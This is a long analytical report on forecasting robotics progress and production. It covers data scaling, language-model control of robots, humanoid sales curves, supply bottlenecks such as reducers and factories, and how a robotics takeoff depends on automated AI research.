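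The robotics company Generalist AI has used far more data. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (November 2025) describes a model trained on 270,000 hours of recorded manipulation. With more of this data, the model got better at predicting the next action on all 16 sets of tasks, from building with Lego to packing fast food, and real robots succeeded more often. The company says these prediction errors follow a power law, which it uses to estimate how much data a customer's task will need. The trend held only for large models. Those with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) stopped improving, while those with seven billion continued to improve.

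Five months later, the company announced GEN-1, trained on over 500,000 hours of data. Generalist AI reports an average success rate of 99% on tasks where GEN-0 reached 64%, and one robot folded 200 boxes in a row without help. Under both curves in the table, doubling the data would have raised the success rate from 64% to only between 70% and 74%.

Most of the improvement therefore probably came from something other than the amount of data. The company mentions better pretraining, learning from experience, human guidance and changes to how the model runs. Someone extrapolating from data alone would have missed these. Extrapolating from the 99% also requires caution, because the company chose the tasks and says others it tried did not reach that level.

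Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, published in August 2026, reports how well the company's newest model transferred to ten short tasks, such as opening jars and taking money out of a wallet. After a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, the model succeeded 59% of the time. Brief further training on five minutes of data per task raised this to 83%. How quickly a robot learns an unfamiliar task is a much better guide to its usefulness in a home than its error in predicting hand movements. But these are one company's results for one model, so they don't yet show a trend that a forecaster could use.

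### How much data, and how soon

In August 2025, the largest models for robotic manipulation used about 1% as much training compute as the largest AI models in other fields, according to Epoch AI. Many of the strongest manipulation systems come from laboratories that also train much larger models, so Epoch AI infers that developers can't yet make good use of more compute for robots. Based on public commentary and correspondence with robotics experts, it considers the shortage of data a key reason.

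The estimate is rough. Epoch AI fitted the trend to 14 leading models and left out many others, including Google's Gemini Robotics, because it couldn't estimate their compute. Its compute figures also include the training of any language model built into a robot's control system. Compute for robot training alone was usually much smaller, so the gap in robot training was wider than the 1% figure suggests.

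Epoch AI's trend line for manipulation rises about 4.5-fold a year, so a hundredfold gap equals about three years of growth. If data became plentiful, developers could close much of that gap at once, which Epoch AI calls a compute overhang. A three-year jump would fall well short of a discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition, but it would matter for a predicted date.

Developers can get more data by recording people, which is cheaper than steering robots by hand. *EgoDex* (2025), which presents a large dataset of such recordings, calls this method "passively scalable" because it doesn't need the same deliberate effort. Generalist AI says it pretrained GEN-1 without robot data, using only recordings from cheap devices that people wore. The model then needed about an hour of robot data for each task.

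Demonstrations can also come from simulation. GEN-1.5 had no simulated data in its pretraining, yet a demonstration recorded in a simulator could guide it in controlling a real robot. This removes the need for a physical demonstration for some tasks, but the simulator still has to represent contact and friction well enough to be useful.

Robots at work could provide the most data. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* suggests that the data shortage could ease quickly as companies deploy more robots. A thousand robots working 20 hours a day would record 7.3 million hours a year, almost 15 times the size of GEN-1's dataset. Much of this would be repetition, which soon stops helping. Companies also won't buy large fleets until robots are useful, so this data would do more to speed up a takeoff than to start one.

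The data's growth rate is as uncertain as its value. Generalist AI's dataset grew from 270,000 hours to over 500,000 in five months, doubling roughly every six months. But the company was already adding 10,000 hours a week in November 2025, and that pace alone would explain almost all of the increase. From April 2026, the dataset would take about a year and a half to reach 5 million hours if it keeps doubling at the same rate, but almost nine years if the company keeps adding 10,000 hours a week. The company says collection is accelerating, so the actual time is probably somewhere in between.

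Holson's rule of thumb, that each step towards handling new situations takes about ten times as much data, shows how much this matters. If the total doubles every $d$ years, then $n$ steps take

$$T = n\,d\,\frac{\ln 10}{\ln 2} \approx 3.3\,n\,d$$

Starting in October 2026, this gives the following dates.

| Data doubles every | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2028 | 2030 | 2031 |
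| 12 months | 2030 | 2033 | 2036 |
| 24 months | 2033 | 2040 | 2046 |

Nobody knows how many steps separate today's robots from ones that could work in almost any home or factory. Even if everyone agreed on two steps, the estimated date would still vary by ten years depending on the speed of data collection. A better training method could also reduce the data needed for each step, and the robots would then arrive earlier than all these estimates.

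### Why software is a poor guide to the rate

Some forecasters might apply the rate of progress in software to robotics, because software progress is fast and well measured. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) tests whether similar trends hold in other domains. It uses the 50% time horizon, which is like the 80% horizon but requires the model to succeed only half the time.

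| Field | Horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and math contests | About 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Not directly comparable | About 20 months |

METR measured progress in driving with a separate method, based on the time between failures. For simulated manipulation, it lists task-by-task results from the RLBench benchmark among the data it would like to analyse in future. Driving is therefore the closest comparison to a working robot. Tesla's driving improved at about a fifth of the rate of software, if software's doubling time is four months. Cutting failures a thousandfold requires about ten doublings, or a little over three years at the software rate and almost 17 years at Tesla's.

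Progress may be faster on benchmarks than in the real world because, according to METR, benchmark tasks are usually cheap to run and score, so developers can train models on similar tasks by trial and error. Trial and error is slower and more expensive with cars and robots. Driving was the only field in the comparison where METR did not rely on benchmarks. METR also suspects that researchers tend to publish benchmarks in fields that are about to progress, which would make the typical rate of progress look too fast.

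The result shows that a forecaster can't assume robots will improve as fast as software. But one company's cars can't establish a rate for all robots, and warehouse robots don't need to be as safe as cars. The result also doesn't support the idea that progress on physical tasks will stop, because none of the fields METR examined showed growth that was clearly slower than exponential.

Another problem with applying time horizons to robots is that the measure works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for the machine. METR found that questions about longer videos were not much harder than questions about shorter ones. The same may be true of robot tasks. A person can thread a needle in seconds and needs minutes to walk across a large warehouse, but robots are much better at crossing the warehouse.

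METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes similar exponential trends in other fields, but predicts that time horizons will differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. As METR noted in 2025, the date of full automation will probably depend on the last skills AI masters. For robots, those may be skills nobody measures yet.

### Language models at the controls

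Better language models can also improve robots. In August 2025, Anthropic asked two teams of employees with no robotics expertise to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude, the company's language model. Claude couldn't do the tasks by itself at the time, and got stuck trying to connect to the robot.

Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, repeated most of the tasks with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, working almost alone. It took less than ten minutes to do the four tasks that both teams had completed, which had taken the team with Claude 181 minutes and the team without it 361. Anthropic had not made a concerted effort to improve Claude's robotics skills, and Ilie and colleagues attribute the gain to general scaling.

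Most of the work was programming, such as connecting to the dog's camera and writing software to recognise the ball. Claude could walk the dog into position behind the ball, but it could not control the pushes well enough to bring the ball back. The human teams' programs had also failed at this, although people could do it by steering the dog themselves. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that worked. The experiment is good evidence that setting up a robot is becoming much easier, but it doesn't show similar progress in handling objects.

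A month later, Anthropic tested physical control more directly in *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026). Twelve language models were given control of several robots, most of them simulated. The combined score rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview, the best model. But when the models had to guide a robot arm themselves, they completed only 0 to 5.5% of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. No model got a humanoid to stand up from the floor, and none could steer a real robot dog once around the office corridors.

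The models were also too slow to control a walking robot's joints in real time, which would take about 83 commands a second. They produced less than one every two seconds. Berman and colleagues paused the simulation while the models worked out each command, so the models would have to run hundreds of times faster to match these scores in real time.

A small change in the tools given to a model could raise its score more than replacing it with a new model. Berman and colleagues gave the models a cursor they could move over the camera image to identify objects and find out how far away they were. On a set of ten tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. A forecaster who plotted scores against the models' release dates would need to keep such tools constant, or she would attribute gains from better tools to faster progress in the models.

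The language models were much more successful when they supervised a model trained for robots. But on familiar tasks they did worse than the robot model alone, because they sometimes overruled it when it was right. On three new tasks that the robot model could never complete alone, Mythos Preview succeeded in a significant share of attempts. General scaling may therefore help robots most with unfamiliar work.

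A leaderboard for RoboLab, NVIDIA's benchmark of simulated manipulation, supports the same conclusion. A Physical Intelligence model from October 2024 completed 5% of attempts, and its successor from April 2025 completed 28%. The leading entry, which uses a language model as an agent, completed 86%, though it also had depth measurements that many other entries lacked. NVIDIA says models rank in about the same order on a real-world benchmark, but that doesn't mean the leader would succeed 86% of the time in a real kitchen.

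It is unclear how regularly advances in language models will improve robots. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) argues that progress in robotics has so far depended only weakly on the best general models. Robot models already contain small language models that understand instructions and recognise objects well enough, so replacing them with better ones doesn't usually help much. If language models now start to direct robots instead, past trends in robot training could be a poor guide to the next few years.

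### The missing threshold

Forecasters can fairly safely extend some of these trends for a year or two. A developer can estimate how much a particular design's prediction error will fall with more data, at least up to about ten times the amount already tested. Forecasters can also follow the growth of datasets and training compute. Success rates are less predictable because a new method can change them suddenly, as GEN-1 did. None of these trends shows how reliable robots must be before buyers would want them in large numbers.

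In *The One Nine Thesis*, Rintamaki thinks that robots could handle objects at human speed with 90% general reliability by the end of 2026, though he admits that the available tests are primitive. He is probably wrong about the date, since Figure's robots completed only 56% of their trials in unfamiliar homes in September. Even at 90% reliability, a robot doing five-minute jobs in place of a worker who costs $30 an hour would fail 1.2 of its 12 jobs each hour. Before counting its purchase price, it would save money only if the average failure cost less than $25.

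A robot can break even at 50% reliability if each failure costs $5 of a supervisor's time, but it needs 99% if each failure costs $250 in damaged goods. On the slower curve fitted to Zheng and colleagues' results, going from 90% to 99% would take about 2,500 times as much data, or more than 11 years if data doubled every year. Even with a perfect trend line, a forecaster could therefore be wrong by a decade if she misjudged the cost of a failure.

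## What early sales and factory limits say about growth after the threshold

Early sales show that some buyers think a robot is worth its price, but they can't show how large the market will become or when growth will slow. Humanoid sales are growing fast. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, another report for Epoch AI (Denain and Rivière, 2026), estimates that companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that production had been doubling every six months. Factories and components are a better guide, though to a different question, which is how fast production could grow once buyers want robots in large numbers.

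### The early part of an S-shaped curve

Sales of a successful new product usually grow faster and faster until the market begins to fill up, and then level off. The simplest curve with this shape is the logistic. If $K$ is the ceiling on annual sales, $r$ is the early growth rate and $t_0$ is the midpoint, when sales reach half the ceiling, then

$$S(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t - t_0)}}$$

Long before the midpoint, the exponential term is so much larger than 1 that the 1 hardly matters, which leaves

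$$S(t) \approx K e^{-r t_0}\, e^{r t}$$

This is ordinary exponential growth. A forecaster can work out $r$ from the data, but not $K$ or $t_0$ separately, because they appear only in the combination $Ke^{-rt_0}$. If she doubles the ceiling $K$ and moves the midpoint $t_0$ later by one doubling time, the curve fits early sales just as well.

The curves below all pass through 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and start with sales doubling every six months.

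| Ceiling on annual sales | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 61,000 | 206,000 | 510,000 | 943,000 | 2028 |
| 30 million | 64,000 | 254,000 | 991,000 | 10.6 million | 2030 |
| 1 billion | 64,000 | 256,000 | 1.02 million | 16.1 million | 2033 |

Expected sales in 2026 differ by only 5% between the smallest and largest possible markets, and nobody counts humanoids that accurately. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists three counts for the first half of the year: 19,100, more than 22,000, and more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. Sales could not clearly rule out a ceiling of a million until a market of that size would be close to its midpoint. Distinguishing a ceiling of 30 million from one of a billion would take until about 2030.

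Marketing researchers have long tried to predict sales from early data, often with a model that Frank Bass published in 1969. If $N$ people have bought a product so far and $m$ will eventually buy it, then

$$\text{new buyers per year} = \left(p + q\,\frac{N}{m}\right)(m - N)$$

Here $p$ measures how readily people buy without regard to others, and $q$ measures how strongly they imitate earlier buyers. In *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* (1997), Christophe Van den Bulte and Gary Lilien fitted the model to twelve innovations and refitted it as they added later data. On average, when the number of buyers so far grew by 10%, the estimated market size grew by about 5% and the estimate of $q$ fell by about 10%. In many published studies, the estimated market size was close to the number of people who had already bought, which implied that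 few buyers remained.

The estimates drifted in the same way on simulated data for which the Bass model was correct. In conditions typical of marketing studies, the estimated market could be 20% too small and the estimate of imitation 30% too high. Van den Bulte and Lilien attribute the drift to data that contain too little information to estimate all the unknowns. Making the model more flexible increased the drift. *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* (2002), by Albert Bemmaor and Janghyuk Lee, found that the drift can also go the other way, depending on the skew of the adoption curve. A forecaster therefore can't fix the problem with a standard correction.

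If robot sales doubled every six months, a 20% error in the estimated size of the market would move the midpoint of the growth curve by only about two months. But the errors are larger when the data are noisy, cover few years and end far below the ceiling, and data on humanoid sales may have all three problems.

### What today's buyers want robots for

If humanoid production keeps doubling every six months, it will reach about 65 million a year by 2031. (Denain and Rivière give 75 million, presumably because they extrapolate from a fitted trend.) If it doubles every nine months, it will reach about 4 million, and if it doubles every twelve months, about 1 million. A three-month error in the doubling time could therefore make a forecast for 2031 wrong by a factor of sixteen.

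The trend has roughly held so far. Counterpoint counted over 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first nine months of 2026, including more than 16,000 in the third quarter, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026), a Chinese news report. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000, which implies a doubling time of just under seven months.

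Denain and Rivière nevertheless call the humanoid trend "anomalous", partly because small numbers are easy to double. The Chinese company PrimeBOT is an extreme example. It announced its 5,000th robot on October 25 and its 10,000th two weeks later, according to Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*. Doubling every two weeks would bring its total to hundreds of billions of robots within a year, while continuing to make 5,000 every two weeks would add 130,000.

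The other reason is that most buyers don't want humanoids for productive work. IDC (2026), a market research firm, found that over 85% of deployments were in performances, education, data collection and guided tours. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) attributes 13% of shipments to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing and logistics. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from robots that greet, guide or serve the public. The market leader, Agibot, expected to have about 1,000 robots in one company's theme parks by the end of the year, while factory and warehouse projects were still proofs of concept.

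One count appears to contradict this. The research firm Smart Analytics Global says industrial and commercial uses made up over 70% of shipments in the first half of 2026, up from about 50% a year earlier, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). But commercial use can include entertainment. ChinaTalk's *The Robots Are Here* reports that commercial users are a growing share of customers at Unitree, another leading maker, and that most of them seem to want the robot to dance.

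Theme parks' demand for robots has little to do with warehouses' demand. If robots became good enough for warehouse work, a second and probably much larger S-curve would begin, and its size and starting date could not be predicted from sales of dancing robots. Those sales do show that manufacturers can expand quickly. Denain and Rivière also point out that humanoid makers have invested little in automated production so far, so growth could stay fast if useful robots gave them a reason to invest more.

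Robotic arms are a much older market, and production doubles only about every eight years. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, up 11%. The federation expects 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, according to ABC Color's *Cinco millones de robots funcionan actualmente en fábricas de todo el mundo* (2026). At that rate, installations would double about every ten years. But production of arms has levelled off for a long time before, then risen again in the 2010s as Chinese manufacturing expanded. An S-curve fitted during that plateau would probably have put the ceiling too low.

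Professional forecasters don't expect the humanoid trend to last. Smart Analytics Global predicts about 60,000 shipments in 2026 and half a million in 2030, which implies the doubling time will lengthen to about 16 months. In April 2026, IDC forecast just over 510,000 for 2030. After shipments rose 432% in the first half of the year, it raised this to 750,000, according to Webtekno's *İnsansı Robot Sevkiyatında %432'lik Rekor Artış (Yakında İşletmelerde Görmeye Başlayacağız)*. Van den Bulte and Lilien found a similar drift, in which the expected size of the market grows as new sales come in, although IDC may not use that kind of model.

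### Production after a demand shock

A demand shock is a sudden, large rise in the number of robots buyers want. Nobody can use sales of today's humanoids to predict when one will happen, but we can ask how production would respond. Denain and Rivière compare six cases in which war suddenly increased demand for a manufactured product. The table shows the factor by which production multiplied each year before and after each shock, and the last column gives the ratio of the two.

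| Case | Before | After | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

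From the cases they consider most comparable, Denain and Rivière take a range of 1.4 to 2.2. If robot production was multiplying by $M$ each year and a shock accelerates it by a factor $a$, then

$$\text{new doubling time in months} = \frac{12 \ln 2}{\ln(aM)}$$

Four-legged robots are a good test because companies buy them for inspection and security, which makes their trend more reliable than that of humanoids. Production was about 81,000 in 2025 and had been doubling every 10 months. After a shock, the formula gives a doubling time of 5 to 7 months for four-legged robots and about 10 to 20 months for robotic arms. Denain and Rivière's own ranges are similar, at 5 to 8 months for four-legged robots and 10 to 16 months for mature types, including arms.

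The estimate for humanoids assumes a shock at the end of 2027, when the doubling time will have lengthened to about nine months and companies will be making about 200,000 humanoids a year. Three years of accelerated growth would take production to between 10 and 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

This range depends heavily on which cases we include. With all six, it runs from about 5 million to more than 300 million a year. Synthetic rubber accounts for the top, but it is a poor guide because the industry started from almost nothing, where a large multiple is easy to reach. Even so, it took four years to build, with government money and wartime urgency. Drones account for the bottom. Denain and Rivière name them as an example of the 1.4 to 2.2 acceleration, but the figures in their table give only 1.2.

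It is unclear whether wars make the range too high or too low. A wartime government can order car factories to make tanks, and no robot company has that power. But a machine that could do most manual work might be worth far more to its buyers than any product in the table, which would give investors a stronger reason to remove every obstacle. The table also includes only cases in which production rose, so adding shocks that manufacturers failed to meet might lower the estimate.

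### Factories and reducers

Denain and Rivière check the wartime figures against what a manufacturer would need, including a factory. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production of cars in eight months, and they think six to nine months is realistic in China with unlimited money. A new plant in most Western countries takes at least two years, though a company can convert an existing car factory in six to ten months.

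Making 10 million humanoids a year would take around 110 million square feet of factory space, about as much as 20 of Tesla's Texas plants. This estimate assumes that Agility's RoboFab, an early humanoid factory, can make 6,000 robots a year, which is 60% of its target of 10,000. That would be a big increase from the 150 to 500 it makes now, but the resulting output per square foot is close to that of a car factory. Denain and Rivière estimate that building all the plants would take about 40,000 workers and running them another 40,000 to 120,000. These numbers are small for a world industry, so a labour shortage probably wouldn't hold up production.

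Parts are a tighter limit, especially high-precision reducers. A reducer is a set of gears that slows a motor's rotation and increases its turning force, so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. Denain and Rivière's humanoid has six planetary reducers, which carry heavy loads in joints such as the thighs, and four cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers each year. Even if humanoid makers bought them all, either supply would limit production to 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times the number made in 2025. If humanoid production doubled every six months, it would reach that limit around the start of 2028.

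More elaborate hands would lower the limit. Denain and Rivière think humanoids could need three times as many reducers if much of the industry copied Tesla's hands, in which case the world could make only about 170,000 humanoids a year. But warehouse work may not need such hands, and Physical Intelligence has done precise tasks with simple grippers. Suppliers can also expand, because reducers don't require the clean rooms or extreme precision of chipmaking. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 without a shock, and think a shock could raise it 10 to 30 times. Other parts might then run short. Today's recorded supplies of torque sensors and high-resolution encoders, which measure joint positions, would each cover about 1.25 million humanoids a year, although actual supplies are probably larger.

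ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026) reports that Tesla started making its Optimus humanoid in October 2026, in converted car-factory space in California. Musk wants to make 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, or about a million a year, which is twice the number Denain and Rivière think the world's present supply of reducers could support. He warned investors that output would grow slowly at first, and he missed his earlier target of a million robotaxis by 2020.

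Price is less likely to be an obstacle. Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* suggests that costs might fall about 20% with each doubling of production, as they did for solar panels. At that rate, a thousandfold increase in production would cut the cost of a $100,000 humanoid to about $11,000. IDC's figures suggest a slower fall. Shipments grew more than fivefold in a year while the average price dropped 20%, from $37,000 to $29,600, a fall of about 9% per doubling. Even at that pace, the price would reach around $14,500 by the time production grew from its early 2026 rate of about 50,000 a year to 10 million.

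Considering both factories and parts, Denain and Rivière estimate these annual production rates for the end of 2030, three years after the imagined shock.

| Type of robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
| Four-legged robots | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | About 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

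The humanoid figures are lower than the 10 to 30 million from the wartime cases because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories. If production were 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 and kept doubling every nine months without a shock, it would reach 3.2 million a year by the end of 2030, slightly more than the top of the "clearly achievable" range. So either Denain and Rivière's assumed trend is too fast or their lowest figures are too low.

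### Machines that manage, build and wait

The calculation assumes that ordinary people run the whole expansion. This is odd if robots have just become able to do most manual work, because AI that can control them could probably also help design production lines and find suppliers. Binder instead assumes that AI can do all the mental work people do. He uses US government tables of what each industry buys from the others to work out how quickly the economy could redirect its output towards making robots.

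He finds that robot production could rise from near zero to tens of millions of units within a few years. This is several times Denain and Rivière's plausible range but close to their wartime range. Even with AI in charge, machine tools would be scarce at first and electricity generation would take about four years to double. Better management by AI might therefore bring production forward by a year or two, but it would not suddenly raise the number of robots from a few hundred thousand to a billion.

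Denain and Rivière also mostly leave out robots that build robots. This loop, which Forethought calls an industrial explosion, would matter a great deal later but probably not in the first three years. Plants making 10 million humanoids a year would need at most 120,000 workers, so replacing them with robots would not remove the main bottleneck. Robots could help more by making reducers and machine tools. Even without robot workers, production in all three US cases from the Second World War doubled in less than the one year that Davidson and Hadshar estimate for robot factories. A small industry can grow that quickly by taking materials, machines and workers from the rest of the economy, but not once it makes up much of the economy itself.

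The more serious omission is machines that already exist. Factories have 5 million industrial robots, and Binder argues that their hardware has been good enough for decades, because robot arms could match human precision and force long before software could see or plan. Some of these robots could get better software within weeks. But most are already in use and fixed in place, and they may lack suitable cameras or grippers. If an update let each robot do the work of one more person, it would add the equivalent of 5 million workers. That is a lot for manufacturing, but only about 0.25% of all manual workers, assuming there are 2 billion.

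New industrial arms could also be mounted in pairs on wheeled bases, making machines that are useful for many jobs without the difficulty of legs. The industrial robots installed in 2025 would have been enough for about 300,000 such machines, nearly 20 times the number of humanoids made that year. But many of those arms are the wrong size, and diverting arms to this use would leave car and electronics factories short.

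Existing humanoids would add little because there are so few of them, and their hands may not be good enough. In the Asterisk debate, Lee doubts that better software would be enough, because he thinks the humanoids now on sale are much worse than people at handling objects. If he is right, companies would have to design and make new hands after the software was ready, which would lengthen the delay.

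### How much warning there would be

Factory limits make it possible to estimate how long it would take robots that can do most manual work to have a large effect on employment. If 2 billion people each do manual work for 40 hours a week, and a robot works at human speed for 20 hours a day, each robot does the work of 3.5 people. It would then take about 5.7 million robots to do 1% of the world's manual work and 29 million to do 5%.

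The estimates below start from production of 200,000 humanoids a year at the end of 2027. They assume production grows at a steady rate to one of Denain and Rivière's figures for the end of 2030, then doubles every year.

| Annual production at the end of 2030 | Robots made in the three years | Wait for 1% of manual work | Wait for 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 1.9 million | 4.5 years | 6.7 years |
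| 7.5 million | 6 million | 3 years | 4.6 years |
| 15 million | 10 million | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |

So if robots became good enough soon, they would probably take about three to five years to reach 1% of manual work, and four to seven to reach 5%. If they worked at a quarter of human speed, reaching 1% would take one to two years longer. It would also take slightly longer if production started slowly while companies built factories. A country that bought most of the robots would feel the effects sooner, and so would workers in the jobs that robots learned first.

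Drones are an exception because companies already make about 16 million a year. Ukraine's manufacturers started in artisan workshops and raised output of small piloted drones to over 2 million a year. Armies could therefore use better drone software long before humanoids reached most warehouses.

The warning would also be shorter if investors built factories before robots were useful, as Tesla is trying to do. If companies could already make a million humanoids a year, instead of 200,000, when the threshold was crossed, they would save a little over a year even at the slower of the wartime growth rates, provided they could get enough reducers.

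A later breakthrough could leave even less time. Suppose humanoid production doubles every nine months until 2031, with most robots going to entertainment, research and simple jobs. By the end of that year, companies would have made nearly 7 million. If the robots' hands were good enough and most could run new software, a single update could let them do about 1% of the world's manual work within months. The estimate of three to five years therefore holds only while few capable robot bodies exist, and every year of strong sales before the breakthrough shortens it.

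## How the robot date depends on the rest of AI, and what forecasters now say

The breakthrough that makes existing robots useful might come from a robotics company, or from AI systems that have taken over most AI research, including research on robots. Davidson and Hadshar expect a takeoff to follow from the second. A forecaster who agrees with them has to estimate two things:

$$R = A + L$$

Here $A$ is the year in which AI does most AI research, $L$ is the lag before robots are good enough to start a takeoff, and $R$ is the year the takeoff starts. If both estimates follow bell curves and their 80% ranges extend $w_A$ and $w_L$ years either side of the middle, the range for the takeoff extends

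$$w_R = \sqrt{w_A^2 + w_L^2 + 2\rho\,w_A w_L}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two. Suppose a forecaster expects automated AI research in 2038, give or take 8 years, and a lag of 8 years, give or take 6. Her central date for the takeoff is 2046. If her two errors are independent, her range is 2036 to 2056, and if they always go the same way, it is 2032 to 2060. Learning the exact year of automated research would still leave her with a range of 12 years in the independent case.

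The correlation could also be negative. If AI research isn't automated until 2050, robotics will have had another 24 years to improve by ordinary means, so less work will remain and the lag should be shorter.

Published estimates of $A$ cover a much wider range than this forecaster's. The AI Futures Project has returned to its original date of 2027. In spring 2026, the experts on LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, gave a median of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Superforecasters said 2047.

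The 2050 date assumes that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The institute asked experts how likely this was, and the median answer was 80%. It then asked when this would happen, if it does, and the experts gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. If we treat the panel as one forecaster, the chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore 40%, and the unconditional median is around 2057.

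AGI by this definition is also different from automated AI research. It has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. AI could take over AI research before it meets that standard in law or accounting. The same experts expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, twenty years before their date for AGI. The definition leaves out physical work entirely, so using 2050 as a date for robots assumes no lag between AGI and robots.

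### Robots could arrive first

Robotics might also reach the threshold using its own data and money, without waiting for automated research. If it would do so in year $S$, the takeoff starts at whichever date comes first:

$$R = \min(A + L,\; S)$$

A second route makes an early start more likely. If one route has a 30% chance of succeeding by 2035 and the other has 20%, the chance that at least one succeeds is 44% when they are independent, but only 30% when they depend entirely on the same advances.

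Money is one reason to take this route seriously. According to Fortune (2026), Bank of America estimates that funding for humanoid robotics rose from $0.7 billion in 2018 to $4.3 billion in 2025 (State of AI puts the 2025 figure at about $3 billion). The bank expects the cost of parts for a Chinese-made humanoid to fall from $35,000 to under $17,000 by 2030, and annual shipments to rise from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030. The 2026 shipment forecast already looks too high, since Counterpoint had counted only about 38,000 humanoids by the end of September, and the 2030 forecast is well above IDC's 750,000.

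The two routes are closely linked, however. *‘The question is really just how long it will take’* (O'Brien, 2025), a report from a humanoid robot conference, credits the AI boom with drawing investors into a business they used to avoid. The advances behind chatbots have also helped robots learn. A slump in AI would probably delay both routes.

In the Asterisk debate, Cotra forecasts that self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, because she expects companies to automate physical work and software at the same time while AI becomes much more intelligent overall. She also allows that superintelligent systems could bypass robots by directing laboratory research and developing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves.

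### How much AI could shorten the lag

Binder argues that an AI system able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. People already control robots remotely to do household chores, so operating one is arguably a remote job. On this view, robotics needs no separate breakthrough, and the lag between such an AI system and a robotics takeoff is the time it takes to connect the software to enough machines.

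Cotra likewise thinks that software limits today's humanoids more than hardware does. Language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time because developers trained them on a very broad range of text. She expects general-purpose robots to learn many physical jobs together in a similar way. If the software arrives before anyone has solved the remaining hardware problems, companies will still have tens of thousands of robots to test it on.

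Human workers can do the manual work that physical experiments require. In the first stage that Davidson and Hadshar describe, AI directs these workers, who could build test equipment and run trials around the clock. In Forethought's 2026 conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill argue that the case for recursive self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. One reason to think so is that software improves only when someone finds a new idea, and ideas may become harder to find, whereas a factory that can build another factory could double output without any new ideas. They also argue that the number of robots could eventually double every week. One reader replied that tooling and supply chains, not design, have always been the bottleneck in manufacturing.

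Lee argues that the lag will be long because intelligence doesn't remove most of the delays. Six years before the debate, he saw wheeled sidewalk robots, made by a company called Starship, that deliver lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, but he suspects thin profit margins, the human labour needed to maintain the robots, and the further engineering needed to make them reliable and easy to repair, none of which required a technological breakthrough.

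Repairs could be a bigger problem for humanoids. If a motor in the elbow wears out after a week, the robot isn't worth buying, however good its software. Lee also thinks much manufacturing knowledge exists only in workers' heads. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks left behind.

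Cotra replies that companies would already have trained AI on much of this unwritten knowledge, because automating those jobs is profitable. She adds that AI may become good enough at learning that it can read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error. The second reply matters more for the lag, because it concerns how much a machine can learn from each physical attempt.

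To see why, divide the remaining work in robotics into desk work, such as design and programming, and physical work, such as trials, durability tests and building factories. If they would take $D$ and $P$ years at today's pace, one after the other, and AI speeds them up by factors $s$ and $k$, then

$$L = \frac{D}{s} + \frac{P}{k}$$

The table assumes, purely for illustration, that 12 years of desk work and 8 years of physical work remain.

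| Speed-up of physical work | Lag if desk work is 10 times faster | Lag if desk work is 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2 years | 8.1 years |
| 2 times | 5.2 years | 4.1 years |
| 4 times | 3.2 years | 2.1 years |
| 10 times | 2.0 years | 0.9 years |

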